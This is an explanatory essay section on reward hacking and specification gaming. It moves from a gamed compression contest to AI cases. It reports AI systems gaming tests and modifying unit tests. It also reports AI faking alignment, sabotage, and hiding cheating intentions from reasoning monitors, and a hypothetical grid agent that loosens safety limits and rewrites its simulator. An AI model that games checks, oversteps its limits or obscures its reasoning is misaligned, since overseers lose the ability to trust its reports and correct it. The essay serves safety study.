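In one well-known case, a person gamed a measure of description length. Toohey (2025), in *Coding challenge goes wrong*, describes how Mike Goldman offered $5,000 in 2001 to anyone who could compress a file of random data, with the entrant choosing the file's size. A simple counting argument supported his belief that his money was safe. There are 2^n files of n bits but far fewer that are much shorter, so at most one n-bit file in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits.

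Patrick Craig asked whether he could submit several compressed files instead of one, and Goldman agreed. Craig requested a 3-megabyte file and split it into 219 pieces, deleting the same character at each cut. To restore the original, a program only had to join the pieces with that character between them. Craig claimed a saving of 44 bytes. The odds of shortening a random file by that much without such a trick are less than one in 2^350.

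The missing information was in the lengths of the pieces, which a computer's file system stores but Goldman's rules didn't count. Craig deleted one byte at each of the 218 boundaries between the 219 pieces. Recording where those boundaries fall in a file of this size takes over 400 bytes, so the full description was longer than the original file. Goldman refused to pay. Craig had met the rules as written but hadn't done what Goldman plainly meant by "compress".

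Later contests closed this gap by counting more toward the compressed size. In the Million Random Digit Challenge, entrants must write a program that reproduces a file of random digits, and the program and any data file it uses must together be smaller than the original (Nelson, 2009). Nobody had succeeded between 2002 and the time Nelson wrote.

The Hutter Prize, which offers a nominal €500,000 for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia text, counts the size of the decompressor as well as that of the compressed file. Otherwise, according to the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, someone could submit an empty archive with a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains the entire text, and score zero. A two-part code counts the model as well as the data for the same reason.

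Small errors in the accounting can bring the problem back. If each bit of the model counted as half a bit, moving all the text into the model would give the shortest total. The prize also counts the size of the compressor. If an entrant submits the compressor, decompressor and archive separately, the organisers add the sizes of the compressor and archive to twice the size of the decompressor. Without the doubling, an entrant could submit an almost empty compressor that outputs an empty archive, and hide the real archive in the decompressor.

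These rules make the score an accurate measure of length, but they don't make the winning entry readable. The organisers note that a file compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, and that aliens would find our broadcasts harder to decipher the better we compress them. Entrants might also be tempted to write short, obscure decompressors, but the organisers aren't worried because a typical decompressor takes less than 100 kilobytes, or 0.01% of the original text. That is a good answer if the aim is a fair contest, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to find out what the compressor had learned about Wikipedia.

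### Does anything have to act, or want anything?

The term "reward hacking" suggests an agent looking for a loophole, and some agents now behave this way. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reported on agents that went far beyond their task during an evaluation. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their scorer worked.

The formal definitions don't require any intent to cheat. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards higher proxy rewards. In one of their examples, simulated evolution, which has no intentions, designed a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Similarly, a search for short reporters can return the human simulator even though neither the search nor the reporter has any goals.

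An encoding can go wrong without acting on anything, and before anyone uses it. Agents add a further danger because, unlike a file, they can change what the objective measures. Krakovna and colleagues observe that every objective has a physical form, either as a program on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, and that an agent in the real world may be able to tamper with it. An example is an agent that reprograms its delusion box to show itself a blank screen.

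Training on a hackable reward can also change how a system behaves outside the training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for instance by pretending to be aligned or attempting sabotage. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

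### Where the failure shows

A flipped Lego block gets a high score, but anyone who looks at it can see the problem. With AI agents, people may have to inspect each attempt to find the problem. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it scored cheating.

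The same behaviour can produce different success rates depending on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes another 20 by cheating and fails the rest. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if METR leaves out the tasks where the model cheated. Choosing between these figures requires deciding what the test was meant to measure.

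*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that one model caught far more reward hacking by another when it could read the other model's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The reasoning often contained an explicit plan to cheat.

Some hacks fool the people watching. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object while people judged its attempts. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. This resembles the vault example, where the footage still shows a diamond that is gone. But a person could expose the robot hand's trick by walking around to the other side, while ARC's imagined breaker may assume tampering that nobody could detect from any angle.

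When two codes have equal length, both the score and the behaviour may look correct. A compressor that stores (D xor L, L) reproduces every frame perfectly. The problem arises only when a person or another program misreads the first bit as D, so an ambiguous code is more like a labelling error than an act of dishonesty.

### More optimisation

Stronger optimisation usually makes reward hacking worse. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole that a better one would find. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

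Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical version of this concern. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how an agent brings them about. A robot with random controls falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world to achieve that objective. Under their assumptions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind is safe only if the objective contains a prohibitively large amount of information about what its designer wants.

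Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how much information an objective contains about the designer's preferences. If the designer conveys her preferences in a message of k bits, the resulting objective can't contain more than k bits of information about them. A short specification is consistent with many possible preferences, and a capable agent may pursue an outcome that is good under only a few of them. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results, not just safe ones. They report no experiments, so their work doesn't show whether current objectives contain too little information.

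When description length is the training objective, whether more optimisation helps depends on which encoding is shortest. A better search helps if the shortest encoding is the intended rule, as in the parity experiment, but if it's the human simulator, a better search is more likely to find that instead. People who reward brevity can therefore have good reasons to want stronger optimisation, which is less often true of people worried about reward hacking.

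If two encodings are exactly tied, further optimisation doesn't favour either one. Once training has found a two-bit code for the vault, it can't improve the score. Which code it found may depend on its random starting point, as the results often did for Locatello and colleagues' autoencoders.

### Whether a better measure would help

The designers of the Lego task could also have required the red block to be the right way up and directly above the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues say that it's easy to forget one of these conditions, and that designers often make assumptions they don't notice. For example, the designer of a traffic management system may assume that the software controlling the roads has no bugs.

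Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they know about it. They imagine an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and gets rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both, but it couldn't list every other way of getting the same reward. (They compare this to reports from 2026 of agents that modified unit tests, which check whether code works, to do better on benchmarks.)

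Neth more modestly suggests optimising a proxy only until things start to get worse, then looking for a better one. This requires people to know whether things are improving, but not by how much. It should work for the content-ranking system if its designers notice that the community is suffering. It wouldn't work for the human simulator, because as the reporter gets shorter, its answers still look right to the people checking them.

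Counting file lengths solves the problem with Goldman's challenge, because Craig's method then saves nothing. A similar fix wouldn't help with the two vault codes, because their lengths are already correct and more precise counting would still give a tie. To prefer (D, L), the designer has to add another kind of evidence, such as what happens when someone flips the lamp switch, or one labelled frame with the lamp on.

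### Length penalties on written reasoning

The closest parallel to these problems in current language models is probably a penalty on the length of their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and long reasoning takes time and money, so developers may train a model with a reward that falls slightly with each token.

Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.0001 points for each token of reasoning. It could explain its working in 2,000 tokens or use private shorthand that takes 500, and it would get 90% of answers right either way. It would average 0.70 points with the explanation and 0.85 with the shorthand. If the developers want to be able to read the reasoning, this reward is hackable in the same way as a preference for short reporters.

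Token count is also a poor measure of description length. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits. Ordinary English carries about 2.4 to 5.2 bits per four-character token, based on estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character cited by the Hutter Prize's organisers. A model that made full use of its vocabulary could therefore fit three to seven times as much information into the same number of tokens, but the result would look like gibberish.

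Developers could instead penalize the model for the number of bits each token takes in a fixed code for ordinary English. Unusual shorthand would then take many bits, just as the faint noise in the street maps would have in a code fitted to real maps. But this wouldn't guarantee that words keep their meanings. If a model consistently wrote "left" for right and "right" for left, its reasoning would be about the same length and look just as natural.

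The evidence on readability is mixed, and much of it is indirect. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor could generally learn more about a model's behaviour from longer reasoning than from shorter reasoning. This suggests that a length penalty makes a model harder to monitor by reading its reasoning, though some of what the penalty removes may be repetition that readers don't need. The paper also found that training with rewards had not made the tested models' reasoning much less useful to monitors.

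Reasoning can also become hard to read without any length penalty. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it trained by rewarding correct answers in the right format, mixed languages and wrote working that was difficult to follow. A reward for sticking to one language helped but slightly reduced performance. When Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, their model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. This shows that a model can learn to avoid a penalty on its reasoning without changing the behaviour the developers care about, but it doesn't show what a length penalty would do, because the penalty was for content.

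### One problem or two?

All of these failures can reasonably be treated as one phenomenon. In each, a designer rewards something she can measure, and the measure doesn't fully determine what she wants. Krakovna and colleagues' definition applies equally to an ambiguous code and a flipped block. The practical advice also overlaps, since in both cases the designer should test her system on examples where the intended and unintended solutions produce different results.

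The argument for separating these failures from reward hacking is that a gamed reward scores the wrong behaviour higher, while an ambiguous code gives the intended and unintended encodings the same length. Someone with a hackable reward can reduce the damage by optimising less or by staying close to behaviour she trusts, but neither helps with a tie. However, a small amount of the right evidence can break a tie, whereas overcoming the human simulator's 9,000-bit advantage would take far more.

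The second view seems more useful, provided that it separates failures by whether the objective favours the unintended encoding, not by whether they involve encodings or agents. An unintended encoding that is shorter than the intended one belongs with reward hacking, because the objective favours it and a stronger search makes it more likely. A separate problem arises only when the two encodings are tied in length, or so close that the choice of programming language decides which is shorter.

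Both problems can also occur in the same system. In Anthropic's coding experiment, the reward favoured cheating, which is ordinary reward hacking. But a model that cheats whenever it can and one that cheats only where it has permission would earn the same training scores. A sentence in the instructions changed which of the two the model became.
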